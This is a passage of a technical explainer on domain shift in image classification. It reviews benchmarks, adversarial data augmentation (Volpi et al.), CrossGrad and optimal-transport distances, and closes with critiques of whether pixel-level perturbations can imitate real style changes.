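# Adversarial pixel-level augmentation, synthesised domains and real domain shift

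## What is domain shift, and what must an augmented image do to imitate it?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and its makers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. Its accuracy often drops on pictures from another hospital, camera, city or style of drawing. Researchers call the difference between the two populations of pictures domain shift. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and rather extreme case, in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in the photo collection Caltech101. Its accuracy was 99.6% on that collection but 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

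One remedy for domain shift is to create extra training images. Adversarial data augmentation changes the pixels of existing images in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Other methods create a synthetic domain by redrawing images or generating new ones so that they resemble a population nobody collected. Either approach can help only to the extent that its images prepare the classifier for changes it will actually encounter.

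### Domains, sources and targets

A domain is a joint probability distribution P(X,Y) over images X and labels Y. One hospital's slides with their diagnoses form a domain, and so do all the cartoons in a dataset. The distribution factors as P(Y)·P(X|Y), where P(Y) describes how common each class is and P(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. Either factor can change without the other. If cancer is twice as common among one clinic's patients as among its neighbour's, the clinics differ in P(Y) even if they use identical scanners. Work on augmentation mostly concerns the part of P(X|Y) called style, which is the colour, texture, contrast and rendering that can change while the label stays the same.

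Source domains supply the training data. A target domain is one that the classifier meets only at test time. Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define domain generalisation as the search for a classifier h that minimises

E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the target domain,

where ℓ is the loss and all the training data come from sources whose distributions differ from the target's. The average runs over a distribution of which nobody has a sample, so something has to stand in for it. With several sources, the differences among them give at least a hint of what tends to vary. With a single source even that hint is missing.

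Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the developer has data from the target domain, often images without labels. A hospital that sends its scans to the vendor for retuning before the software goes live is doing adaptation, whereas a vendor that ships the same classifier to every hospital is relying on generalisation. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues introduced the problem of generalisation in 2011 for sorting cells in blood samples, where each patient's data differ and collecting data from every new patient in advance is impractical.

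The simplest substitute for target data is the source data itself. Plain training pools all the source images and minimises the average loss on them, ignoring which domain each came from. Papers call it empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "Vanilla" or "Deep-All", and it is a surprisingly strong baseline. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, tested it on VLCS, a benchmark built from four photo collections. It averaged 72.0% accuracy on unseen collections, against 68.6% for the best earlier purpose-built method. The comparison somewhat favours plain training, because the earlier methods used fixed, pre-extracted features while the baseline retrained its whole network.

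### What changes between real domains

Domain shifts change images in different ways. Going from photos to sketches changes the rendering style. A pencil giraffe loses its colour and most of its coat pattern but roughly keeps its outline. Going from day to night changes the recording conditions. The same street and cars look darker and noisier, and headlights add bright objects that were absent from the daytime images. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) describe this second kind of shift in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, where a self-driving car must cope with weather and cities absent from its training data.

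Domain shift can come from a change of site or instrument, such as moving from one hospital's scanner to another's. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift between chest X-ray collections to different scanners and acquisition protocols, and they list wildlife camera traps and pathology slides among the other commonly used test cases. A classifier may not cope with such a change even when a person barely notices it.

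All of these are natural shifts when they arise from how real data were collected. Blurring test photos on a computer also produces a new distribution, but that shift is artificial, and a model that handles it may not handle natural shifts.

### Three benchmarks and how researchers use them

Much of the evidence on synthetic domains comes from three small benchmarks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*, assembled one of them, Digits-DG, from four existing collections of digit images, taking 600 images per class from each. MNIST holds handwritten digits, and SVHN holds house numbers photographed in the street. The other two domains are synthetic. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended over patches of colour photos, and SYN contains computer-rendered digits in varying fonts and colours. SYN's makers chose the variation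 to simulate SVHN, but *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes the two as still rather distinct, mainly because of the structured clutter behind real house numbers.

PACS is named after its four domains: 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Each image shows one of seven classes, such as dog, guitar or house. Li and colleagues built it because they thought the existing photo-only benchmarks were too easy. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, a dataset for work on adaptation that covers 65 kinds of everyday object. Its domains are Art, Clipart, Product (Amazon images without a background) and Real-World (ordinary camera photos).

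In the standard test, called leave-one-domain-out, researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth without any adjustment, repeat until each domain has been the test domain, and average the four accuracies. Choosing among trained models without using the held-out domain is a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracies below for plain training in their image-generation paper.

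| Benchmark | Classes | Images | Accuracy on each held-out domain (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 10 | 24,000 | MNIST 95.8, MNIST-M 58.8, SVHN 61.7, SYN 78.6 | 73.7 |
| PACS | 7 | 9,991 | Photo 96.0, Art 77.0, Cartoon 75.9, Sketch 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 15,588 | Art 58.9, Clipart 49.4, Product 74.3, Real-World 76.2 | 64.7 |

Accuracy varies widely between the domains behind these averages. MNIST and PACS photos leave little room for improvement, so most of the possible gains are in two or three hard domains. The 96.0% on photos comes with a caveat, because the network used for PACS and Office-Home had already been trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection, and photos were hardly new to it. The Digits-DG row reappears unchanged three years later in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (2023), which suggests that researchers copy this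 baseline rather than rerun it.

The damage done by domain shift can be measured by the deployment gap, which is accuracy on held-out data from the source domains minus accuracy on new real domains. None of the numbers in the table gives this gap. Li and colleagues computed something similar. They compared a classifier trained and tested within one domain with a classifier trained on the other domains, and found an average loss of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. Their version has the advantage of allowing for target domains that are hard even without shift. On Office-Home, for example, Venkateswara and colleagues trained a simple classifier within each domain, and it scored 66.4% on Product but only 45.0% on Art. Some of the low accuracy on Art would therefore remain with no shift at all.

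The benchmarks also cover the kinds of shift unevenly. Digits-DG and PACS mostly vary style, while Office-Home also varies background and viewpoint. None of them tests a shift from day to night or from one scanner to another, so a method's five-point gain on PACS is evidence of how it handles drawings and paintings, but its value in a hospital needs separate evidence.

### What an augmented image has to do

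Augmentation makes a new training pair (A(x), y) from an existing pair (x, y), where A is a transformation of the image. The original pair usually stays in the training set, and the classifier minimises the loss on both. The new image keeps the label y without anyone inspecting the image.

Augmentation must therefore preserve the label, so A(x) must still show the class given by y. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, puts a 9 labelled "6" in the training set. Strong changes of colour or texture carry the same risk less obviously, for instance when the colour of a stain identifies the disease. A survey of these methods, *Domain Generalization Through Data Augmentation* (2025), warns that poorly tuned changes of geometry or appearance can mislead the model and hinder generalisation.

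The image must also fall outside the source distribution. Mirroring a photo of a horse can help against overfitting, but it produces another photo much like those already in the source, and no closer to a sketch. Zhou and colleagues test whether an image has left the source distribution with a domain classifier, a network trained to identify which source domain an image comes from. They look for transformations that make it misidentify the domain while the label classifier still predicts the right class. This is imperfect evidence, because if paintings and cartoons are both source domains, a painting altered to resemble a cartoon could pass the test while still resembling the source data.

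Finally, A must vary the properties that differ between domains. In one of their experiments, they trained on MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN, using a learned transformation that altered pixel values, and tested on MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles. Accuracy was 96.6% on upright digits and 40.3% on digits rotated by 50 degrees. Letting the transformation also change the geometry of the training images raised accuracy at 50 degrees to 46.6%, which recovered only a small part of the loss.

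These demands conflict, because the further an image is from the source data, the harder it is to be sure of its label. Realistic variation is the hardest requirement to check, because that would take target data, which domain generalisation by definition lacks. Designers have to infer the likely changes from differences among their sources or from outside knowledge, such as how scanners differ. Applying any augmentation A evenly across the training set also leaves the class proportions P(Y) unchanged, so it cannot imitate a shift in them.

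### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss of a network with parameters θ, and its gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises it. Tiny steps are enough because their effects add up. For a linear classifier with n inputs and average weight size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so if m were 0.01, a step of 0.007 would shift the score by about 10.5. On MNIST, with a much larger step of 0.25, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the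 altered digits, which people could still read easily. The paper also describes training on such images to make the network more resistant. Unlike ordinary augmentation, this uses images that are unlikely to occur naturally, to expose flaws in the model. Judged by the demands above, a small adversarial step preserves labels well but has no particular claim to realism.

### Measuring the distance between domains

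To say how far a set of augmented images has moved, many papers use the optimal transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, start from the simplest case, two sets of n points each, where a plan pairs every point xᵢ with a partner y_σ(i), and the distance is the smallest achievable value of

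(1/n) · Σᵢ c(xᵢ, y_σ(i)),

with c the cost of moving one point to another. For general distributions a plan may split the probability at a point among several destinations.

If a source domain has two images with brightness 0.2 and 0.4, and a target domain has two with brightness 0.6 and 0.8, optimal transport finds the plan for moving the source images onto the target images with the smallest average change in brightness. Moving 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 changes each image by 0.4. The crossed plan changes them by 0.6 and 0.2, which also averages 0.4. No plan can do better, because mean brightness has to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If the target were 0.5 and 0.7 instead, the smallest average change would be 0.3. A measure that only checked whether the two sets share any values would rate both targets as completely different from the source. Optimal transport is used because it also reflects how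 far the images moved.

Everything then depends on the cost. Measured pixel by pixel, colouring a grey photo is a long journey, although the content has not changed. Volpi and colleagues therefore measure cost between the network's internal features z, taken from its last hidden layer:

c((z, y), (z′, y′)) = ½‖z − z′‖² + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y′}.

The infinite term rules out any plan that moves an image to a different label, but it keeps only the recorded label fixed. Whether the altered image still shows that class depends on whether the network's features track content, which is an assumption. The term also makes two domains with different class proportions infinitely far apart, because some probability mass would have to move between labels.

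Methods use distance from the source in opposite ways. Volpi and colleagues train against the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the source, while *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020) pushes generated domains away from the sources. Neither use of distance distinguishes a plausible new domain from an implausible one that is equally far away.

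## How does adversarial data augmentation make its images?

Volpi and colleagues start with a single source domain, P₀, and in place of the missing target they put the most damaging distribution they can find close to P₀. Their classifier, with parameters θ, should minimise

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; (X, Y))] : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }.

Here D is the optimal transport distance, ρ is a radius around the source, and "sup" means the largest average loss over all distributions P within that radius. If this loss is small and the real target lies inside the radius, the classifier will also do well on the target. Without target data, we can only choose ρ by guessing how different the next city or hospital will be.

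Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation. The method builds on the version in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017). They chose optimal transport because it lets the worst-case distribution contain images that never occur in the source. Under some other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case could only change how often existing images occur.

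Sinha and colleagues measured distance on the input itself, which for images is the pixels, because they wanted to protect against changes too small to see. Volpi and colleagues wanted to protect against large, visible changes, so they used the feature-based cost from the previous section, written c_θ below.

### From a worst distribution to a worst image

A direct search over all distributions within the radius is intractable. Volpi and colleagues therefore drop the fixed radius and charge for distance instead:

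minimise over θ: sup_P { E_P[ℓ(θ; (X, Y))] − γ · D_θ(P, P₀) }.

P can now be any distribution, but each unit of distance from the source adds a penalty of γ. A larger γ therefore keeps the worst-case distribution closer to the source. The subscript in D_θ means that the network's own features define the distance, so the distance changes as the network learns.

The penalty makes the problem much easier, because the images no longer share a budget. Under a fixed radius, moving one image a long way leaves less room for moving the others. Under a price per unit of distance, each image has its own best trade between higher loss and higher cost, whatever happens to the rest. The worst case over distributions then equals the source average of a quantity that one can compute image by image, the robust surrogate loss:

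φ_γ(θ; (x₀, y₀)) = sup_x { ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − γ · c_θ((x, y₀), (x₀, y₀)) }.

Here x₀ is a source image, y₀ is its label, and x ranges over all possible images. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of φ_γ with respect to θ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the image x* that attains the maximum. The method therefore finds x*, keeps the label y₀, and trains on the pair like any other example.

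This shortcut also limits the kind of images the method can make. The worst-case distribution consists of source images that have each been moved, so every new image is an altered version of one source image. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) objects to pointwise methods in general on these grounds, because their samples are in effect confined to perturbations of training points. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, avoid the restriction by taking the worst case over the distributions that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise in steps. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) still uses the older formulation, optimising against the worst distribution in an optimal transport ball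 around the source.

The penalty and the radius are two descriptions of the same trade-off. Sinha and colleagues state the exact link, which holds for continuous losses and costs:

sup { E_P[ℓ] : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_{P₀}[φ_γ] },

where "inf" means the smallest value. For a given radius, the γ that attains the minimum on the right is the matching penalty. The match depends on the loss, however, and the loss changes throughout training. Someone who fixes γ, as both groups do in practice, no longer knows which radius the classifier is training against.

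### How far the features move

Both the loss and the cost depend on the image only through its feature vector z. One can therefore treat the problem as a choice of z, provided that some image exists for every feature vector. In one dimension, suppose the loss rises along a straight line with slope 2. The quantity to maximise is the gain in loss minus the penalty:

2(z − z₀) − (γ/2)(z − z₀)².

Its derivative, 2 − γ(z − z₀), is zero at z − z₀ = 2/γ. With γ = 1 the feature moves by 2, and with γ = 10,000 it moves by 0.0002. The move raises the loss by 4/γ and incurs a penalty of 2/γ, so the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 2/γ.

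In the same example, the radius ρ is half the squared distance each image moves, averaged over all images. If every image moves by 2/γ, ρ is 2/γ², which is 2 for γ = 1 and 0.00000002 for γ = 10,000. Volpi and colleagues describe γ as inversely proportional to ρ, but here ρ is inversely proportional to the square of γ.

With many features, the same calculation gives a shift of roughly (1/γ)·∇_zℓ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features divided by γ. Real losses curve, and the curvature changes the answer. If the loss in the one-dimensional example had slope 2 at the start and a constant second derivative h, the feature would move by 2/(γ − h). With γ = 1 and h = 0.5 that is 4 instead of 2, because the loss gets steeper along the way. Volpi and colleagues prove the general version, in which the shift is approximately

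(1/γ) · (I − (1/γ)∇²_zℓ)⁻¹ · ∇_zℓ.

The proof requires γ to exceed the largest curvature of the loss, since otherwise the reward for moving could grow faster than the penalty. Sinha and colleagues rely on a similar condition in pixel space. Once γ is large enough, the function to maximise has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly, but a large γ also limits protection to small changes. The proof also assumes that every feature vector corresponds to some image. Networks whose last hidden layer cannot output negative numbers violate this assumption, so the formula describes the method only roughly.

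The direction of the shift is easier to interpret. For the usual softmax loss, which turns class scores into probabilities p_j, the gradient is

∇_zℓ = Σ_j p_j θ_j − θ_y,

where θ_j is the weight vector for class j and y is the correct class. The features move away from the weights of the correct class and towards those of the classes with which the classifier already confuses it. With only two classes the gradient is (1 − p_y)(θ_other − θ_y). An image that the classifier gets right with 50% confidence therefore moves about fifty times as far as one that it gets right with 99% confidence. The augmentation concentrates on whatever the current classifier finds doubtful, and a clear, typical 7 hardly changes.

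To a first approximation, training on the surrogate adds ‖∇_zℓ‖²/(2γ) to the ordinary loss. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1/γ, but the proof in its appendix gives 1/(2γ), which agrees with the example above.) Volpi and colleagues interpret this added term as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. It pulls the probability-weighted average of the class weights towards the weights of the correct class, whereas ordinary regularisers pull the weights towards zero.

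### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between training the network and altering images.

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps.
2. Draw images from the dataset and alter each one by gradient ascent, repeating x ← x + η·∇ₓ{ℓ − γc_θ} with the network held fixed.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset under their old labels.
4. After K rounds of this, train the network on the enlarged dataset.

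At the first ascent step, the image has not moved, so the penalty's gradient is zero. That step follows the gradient of the loss alone, much like the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues but without taking the sign. The penalty affects the update only once the features have moved from their starting point.

Each round starts from the previous round's images and measures the penalty from there, so movement can accumulate. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 1, a single round moves the feature by 2, and four rounds would move it by 8 if the slope stayed the same. Later moves may be smaller, because the network trains on the altered images between rounds, which tends to flatten the loss around them. Nothing in the formula except the number of rounds limits the total distance from the original photograph. The printed algorithm draws its images at random from the enlarged dataset,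 so some will be originals and others will have moved several times already.

The effect of γ also depends on the step size and the number of ascent steps. For digits, Volpi and colleagues used 15 steps with η = 1. With the same settings in the one-dimensional example, where the feature itself is the input, 15 steps of about 2 units reach only 30 for γ = 0.000001, although the formula puts the maximum 2,000,000 units away. For γ = 0.01 the maximum is 200 units away and the ascent reaches 28. So two penalties that differ by a factor of 10,000 produce almost the same image. With γ = 10,000, the ascent overshoots the maximum and diverges. Real features respond to pixels on their own scales, so these distances do not carry over to a real run, but the dependence on step size and number of steps does.

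A conference reviewer of Volpi and colleagues' paper doubted that distances between features mean much early in training, when the network has learned little. The published settings give this doubt some support. In the digit experiments, the network trains for 100 steps of 32 images each before the first round of ascent. That is 3,200 images, less than a third of the training set. The first altered images are therefore kept "close in meaning" to their originals using features from a network that has barely started to learn what digits look like, though later rounds use better features.

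### Results on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN and USPS (handwritten digits from postal codes). They averaged the results over repeated runs (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number). The table shows percentage accuracy with γ = 1.

| Test domain | Plain training | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
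| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 |

After four rounds, the classifier gained 5.2 points on SVHN, 3.6 on MNIST-M and 3.5 on SYN, but lost 2.1 on USPS. These changes are modest relative to the run-to-run spread of one to three points, but they are consistent across settings. With two rounds, all eleven values of γ tested, from 0.000001 to 10,000, beat plain training on the first three domains. A single round sometimes gave no improvement. The number of rounds mattered more than γ, which helps because there is no target data for tuning γ. Even with the best setting, the classifier misread about 65% of the street numbers in SVHN.

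The drop in accuracy on USPS is just as consistent, since none of the 44 combinations of γ and K matched plain training there. Volpi and colleagues suggest that USPS is so similar to MNIST that training for the worst case does not explore the region where it lies, and they conjecture a trade-off between performance on distant domains and on near ones. This is plausible, although the plainly trained model already misclassified a fifth of the USPS digits, so the two collections are not very close. Results on held-out MNIST digits would have helped to settle the question, but the paper gave none, as another reviewer pointed out. The reviewer wondered whether the method might fail on the source domain itself. Without the MNIST accuracy, one also cannot compute the deployment gap, which can shrink because accuracy on the source has fallen.

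The main change from the earlier work, measuring distance between features instead of pixels, was not tested very thoroughly. With one round and γ = 10,000, the feature version did better on the unseen domains. But γ multiplies distances in different units in the two versions, so the same value has a different effect in each. The pixel version may have done worse because its images moved by a less useful amount. A fair comparison would have tuned γ separately for each version.

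The method beat dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training, on the three more distant domains. It also added to the benefit of ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. This suggests that the altered images do more than ordinary regularisation, although the mathematics above shows that the two are similar.

Because nobody knows the right γ in advance, Volpi and colleagues also trained seven classifiers with different values and used whichever was most confident on each test image. This did better than the single models and an equally large group of plainly trained networks, though again with no improvement on USPS. Confidence is only a rough guide, since networks can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images.

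They also compared their method with ADDA, an adaptation method that uses unlabelled target images. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. The augmented classifier was better on SYN, even though it was trained without any target images. ADDA failed to converge on SVHN, the hardest domain, so the two methods could not be compared there.

### Results on street scenes

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-rendered street scenes. The task was to assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 images of one place under one condition (dawn, fog, night, spring or winter) and tested on other places under all five. They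 used one round of augmentation and set γ to 1, a value they call arbitrary.

The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the five test conditions, for night images and for the clearest failure.

| Training images | Test location | Plain training | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, night | New York-like city | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Highway, night | Old European town | 14.5 | 23.0 |
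| New York-like city, night | Highway | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| New York-like city, night | Old European town | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| New York-like city, spring | Highway | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| New York-like city, spring | Old European town | 24.6 | 22.2 |

For networks trained on night images, adversarial augmentation raised the average score in all four cases, and in one of them the score nearly doubled. Volpi and colleagues explain that a plainly trained network becomes strongly biased towards dark scenery and that training on worst cases overcomes the bias. This fits the large gains from night to spring. But the score also rose from 13.9 to 24.8 when the network was trained on the highway at night and tested in the New York-like city at night, and a bias towards darkness cannot fully explain that gain. Some of the benefit may come from less overfitting to 900 images of one road.

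Networks that trained on highway images improved under all five conditions, while those that trained on the New York-like city in spring got worse in both new places. The shift is also artificial in the sense of the previous section, because a graphics program produced both the weather and the streets. The scores are also low throughout, and a network that scores 20% with augmentation is still far from able to guide a car.

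### CrossGrad: following the domain classifier

Volpi and colleagues alter an image in whichever direction raises the label loss, which may be unrelated to how domains differ. When several source domains are available, the differences between them are a better guide to domain shift. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, 2018) uses these differences in a method called CrossGrad.

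They treat each image x as a combination of its label y and a set of continuous domain features g. In their example, fonts are discrete, but they differ in properties that vary continuously, such as slant and ligature size. A new font is then a new point in a space that the known fonts partly fill. The ideal augmentation would take a letter A in one font and replace its g with a random draw from all possible fonts, without changing the letter.

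Nobody can separate the two ingredients that cleanly, so CrossGrad takes a small step instead. It trains a domain classifier, which extracts an estimate of g from the image and uses it to predict the domain d. With J_d as the loss of this classifier, the new image is

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ_d(x, d).

The step makes the image less recognisable as a member of its own domain. An upright letter might become slightly slanted, if slant distinguishes the training fonts. The step is deliberately small because the estimate of g may contain traces of the label, and a large step could change the letter along with the font.

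A second precaution is to train the two classifiers together, each on images that the other has helped to alter. The label classifier, with loss J_l, minimises

(1 − α) · J_l(x, y) + α · J_l(x + ε∇ₓJ_d, y),

and the domain classifier minimises

(1 − α) · J_d(x, d) + α · J_d(x + ε∇ₓJ_l, d),

where α sets the weight of the altered images. The first line is ordinary augmentation. The second protects the label. Suppose one font's training images were mostly As and another's mostly Bs. The domain classifier could then tell the fonts apart by the letters, and its gradient would start to turn As into Bs. Training it to give the same answer when an image moves in a label-changing direction discourages this shortcut. If label and domain are completely correlated, no training scheme can separate them, and CrossGrad reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

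CrossGrad computes its altered images from the original batch at every training step, so the changes do not accumulate. Its label classifier receives the estimate of g as an additional input, so it can learn, for example, that the same stroke means different things in different people's handwriting. Some adaptation methods instead try to remove the domain from the network's features.

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023), by one of CrossGrad's inventors, gives a small example of why the method can work. Each input has two coordinates, and the label y is +1 or −1. Apart from noise, the first coordinate equals y in every domain and the second equals βy, where β is −1 and 2 in the two training domains and −4 in the test domain. On average the second coordinate agrees with the label in training, so plain training gives it some weight.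 A classifier that adds the first coordinate to half of the second gives scores of 0.5y and 2y in the training domains, which have the correct sign, but −y in the test domain, which has the wrong sign. CrossGrad spreads the training points along the second coordinate, and the resulting classifier relies on it less.

Shankar and colleagues found that following the domain gradient, as CrossGrad does, gave higher accuracy than following the label gradient with steps of similar size. They tested both on 36 characters in fonts absent from training, and on 111 handwritten characters of the Devanagari script by writers absent from training. With a small network, accuracy on the new fonts was 68.5% for plain training, 71.4% for the label gradient and 72.6% for CrossGrad. On the new writers, the figures were 82.5%, 86.3% and 88.6%. More than half of CrossGrad's gain on each task thus came from altering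 the images at all, and the rest from the choice of direction. With a larger network, the label gradient added only 0.3 points on each task, while CrossGrad added 2.2 on fonts and 0.6 on handwriting. Moving to the larger network without any augmentation added more, 11.7 points on fonts and 9.0 on handwriting.

Everything rests on an assumption about coverage. Shankar and colleagues require that the domain features of the training domains, taken together, have about the same distribution as those of all domains:

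P(g) = Σ P(g|d)P(d) over all domains ≈ Σ P(g|d)P(d)/P(D) over the training domains D,

where P(D) is the total probability of the training domains. If the training fonts have slants of 0, 10 and 30 degrees, a new font at 20 degrees is probably safe and one at 60 degrees is not. Since g has many components, the assumption also concerns their combinations. Training fonts that are either upright and bold or slanted and thin cover the range of both properties, yet they leave out every font that is slanted and bold.

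Shankar and colleagues offer some evidence that the domain classifier learns continuous features. They trained it on digits rotated by fixed angles, with each angle labelled only as a separate category. The features it extracted for digits at 45 degrees fell between those for 30 and 60 degrees, and altering the images scattered their features towards those of the neighbouring angles. But rotation has a single natural ordering, and they leave open whether the result extends to many dimensions or to categorical domains. A photo, a cartoon and a pencil sketch have no obvious order, so it is much harder to say whether two of them cover the third.

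## Why do these images keep the style of the source?

A photograph altered by CrossGrad still looks like a photograph rather than a cartoon or a painting. Zhou and colleagues made this their main objection to adversarial augmentation in their 2020 image-generation paper. They argued that simply following the gradient produces changes too simple to represent a new style or font. They added that such methods derive from adversarial attacks, which are designed to be invisible, so their changes are "too subtle to be representative of real-world domain shift". Compared with the output of their own generator, CrossGrad's changes looked like salt-and-pepper noise, scattered light and dark specks with no meaningful pattern.

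The later survey by Zhou and colleagues describes adversarial methods as "often criticized" for this, citing only the 2020 paper, which has the same first author and proposes a competing method. The criticism may still be right, but it combines claims about the size, pattern and direction of the changes, some of which are better supported than others. It also treats CrossGrad and the method of Volpi and colleagues as much the same, although they differ in the size of their changes.

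### How far can the pixels move?

Adversarial attacks usually limit how much each pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, use a limit of 8/255 for the tiny photos of the CIFAR-10 collection and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Even if every value moves by the full 8/255, the Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one is only

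388 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2.

Brightening every value by 0.2 gives a distance of 388 × 0.2, or 77.6, which is more than six times as far. Two cameras could easily differ by that much on the same scene. Under such a limit, an adversarial step cannot reproduce even this simple change in exposure, let alone turn a photo into a sketch.

Volpi and colleagues wanted large, visible changes, so they set no such limit and penalised distance between features instead. In their street-scene experiment, they altered each image with 50 ascent steps of size 2, which leaves room for visible changes. The paper's three figures only plot scores, so readers cannot check how different the altered images look.

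The criticism that the changes are too subtle applies better to CrossGrad. Its steps are kept small to protect the label, and they can shrink further because the gradient of the domain loss gets smaller as the domain classifier becomes more certain. With two source domains, the gradient is about 500 times smaller at 99.9% confidence than at 50%. Photos and pencil sketches are easy to tell apart, so a domain classifier may soon become almost certain about them, and CrossGrad with a fixed ε would then barely change the images. The method may therefore have the least effect when the domains differ the most. Tuning ε on validation data can offset some of this, but the same ε applies to images the classifier is certain about and images it is unsure about.

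### Why the changes do not add up to a style

A large change in pixel values does not necessarily create a new style. Adding 0.2 to a random half of the values and subtracting 0.2 from the rest also gives a distance of 77.6, but the result looks like television static. A new palette or texture requires many pixels to change together. For example, the blue of a sky has to shift everywhere, and brush strokes have to run in consistent directions.

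The gradient determines a separate change for each pixel. Changes to neighbouring pixels are related because a network's filters cover several pixels at a time, but nothing in the formula favours a consistent palette or texture. In the extreme case where the signs of the gradient were like independent coin tosses, a step of 8/255 per value would typically change the image's average brightness by only 0.00008, compared with 0.031 if every value moved in the same direction. Real gradients are less random than this, but a uniform change would still require all the signs to agree by chance, which will seldom happen.

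Another difficulty, which also applies to Volpi and colleagues' method, is that pixel distance still shapes the images even though the penalty no longer includes it. The gradient is the direction that raises the objective most per unit of distance in pixel space. If recolouring a whole photo and adding a faint pattern would raise the loss equally, gradient ascent favours the faint pattern because it is closer.

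Shankar and colleagues derive a related distortion for CrossGrad. Let 𝕁 be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each domain feature in g responds to each pixel. A pixel step of ε∇ₓJ_d then changes the features by approximately

ε · 𝕁𝕁ᵀ · ∇_g J_d,

whereas the change one would ideally want is along ∇_g J_d itself. Suppose that slant and speckle matter equally to the domain classifier, that they respond to separate patterns of pixels, and that a given amount of pixel change alters the speckle feature ten times as much as the slant feature. The factor 𝕁𝕁ᵀ then makes speckle move 100 times as far as slant. The derivation shows that the pixel step is the first step of a longer search for the intended change in features, and CrossGrad stops after that step.

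So the direction depends on what the network responds to, which need not be what varies between hospitals or cities. The gradient only describes the classifier's response close to the current image. A network may hardly react when a photo becomes slightly greener, yet fail on the flat, saturated colours of a cartoon, and the gradient at the photo does not show this. Defenders of worst-case training reasonably argue that a classifier that ignores colour does not need to train on colour changes, because they cannot hurt it, but this only holds if the classifier ignores large changes as well as small ones.

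### Is distance between features a distance in meaning?

Volpi and colleagues base their defence on the assumption that a network's features reflect content. They cite two earlier works suggesting that, in high-capacity networks, distances between learned features usually correspond to differences in meaning. Their own digit network was small, so it is unclear how far that evidence applies to it.

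Adversarial examples show that two images that mean the same to a person can be far apart in the network's feature space, since an invisible change of pixels can move an image's features across the boundary to another class. A change of colour might also alter the features without altering the meaning. The digit network took colour images as input, but MNIST is grey, so the first phase of training included no coloured digits. Whether turning a digit red changed its features therefore depended on how the network's weights happened to treat the three colour channels.

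Even with ideal features, the penalty would allow a change of style but not cause one. If colouring a digit left its features unchanged, the loss, which depends only on the features, would not change either, so the ascent would have no gradient towards colour. The method can therefore reach a new style only if the network confuses style with content to some extent.

### Larger steps, changed labels and moved shapes

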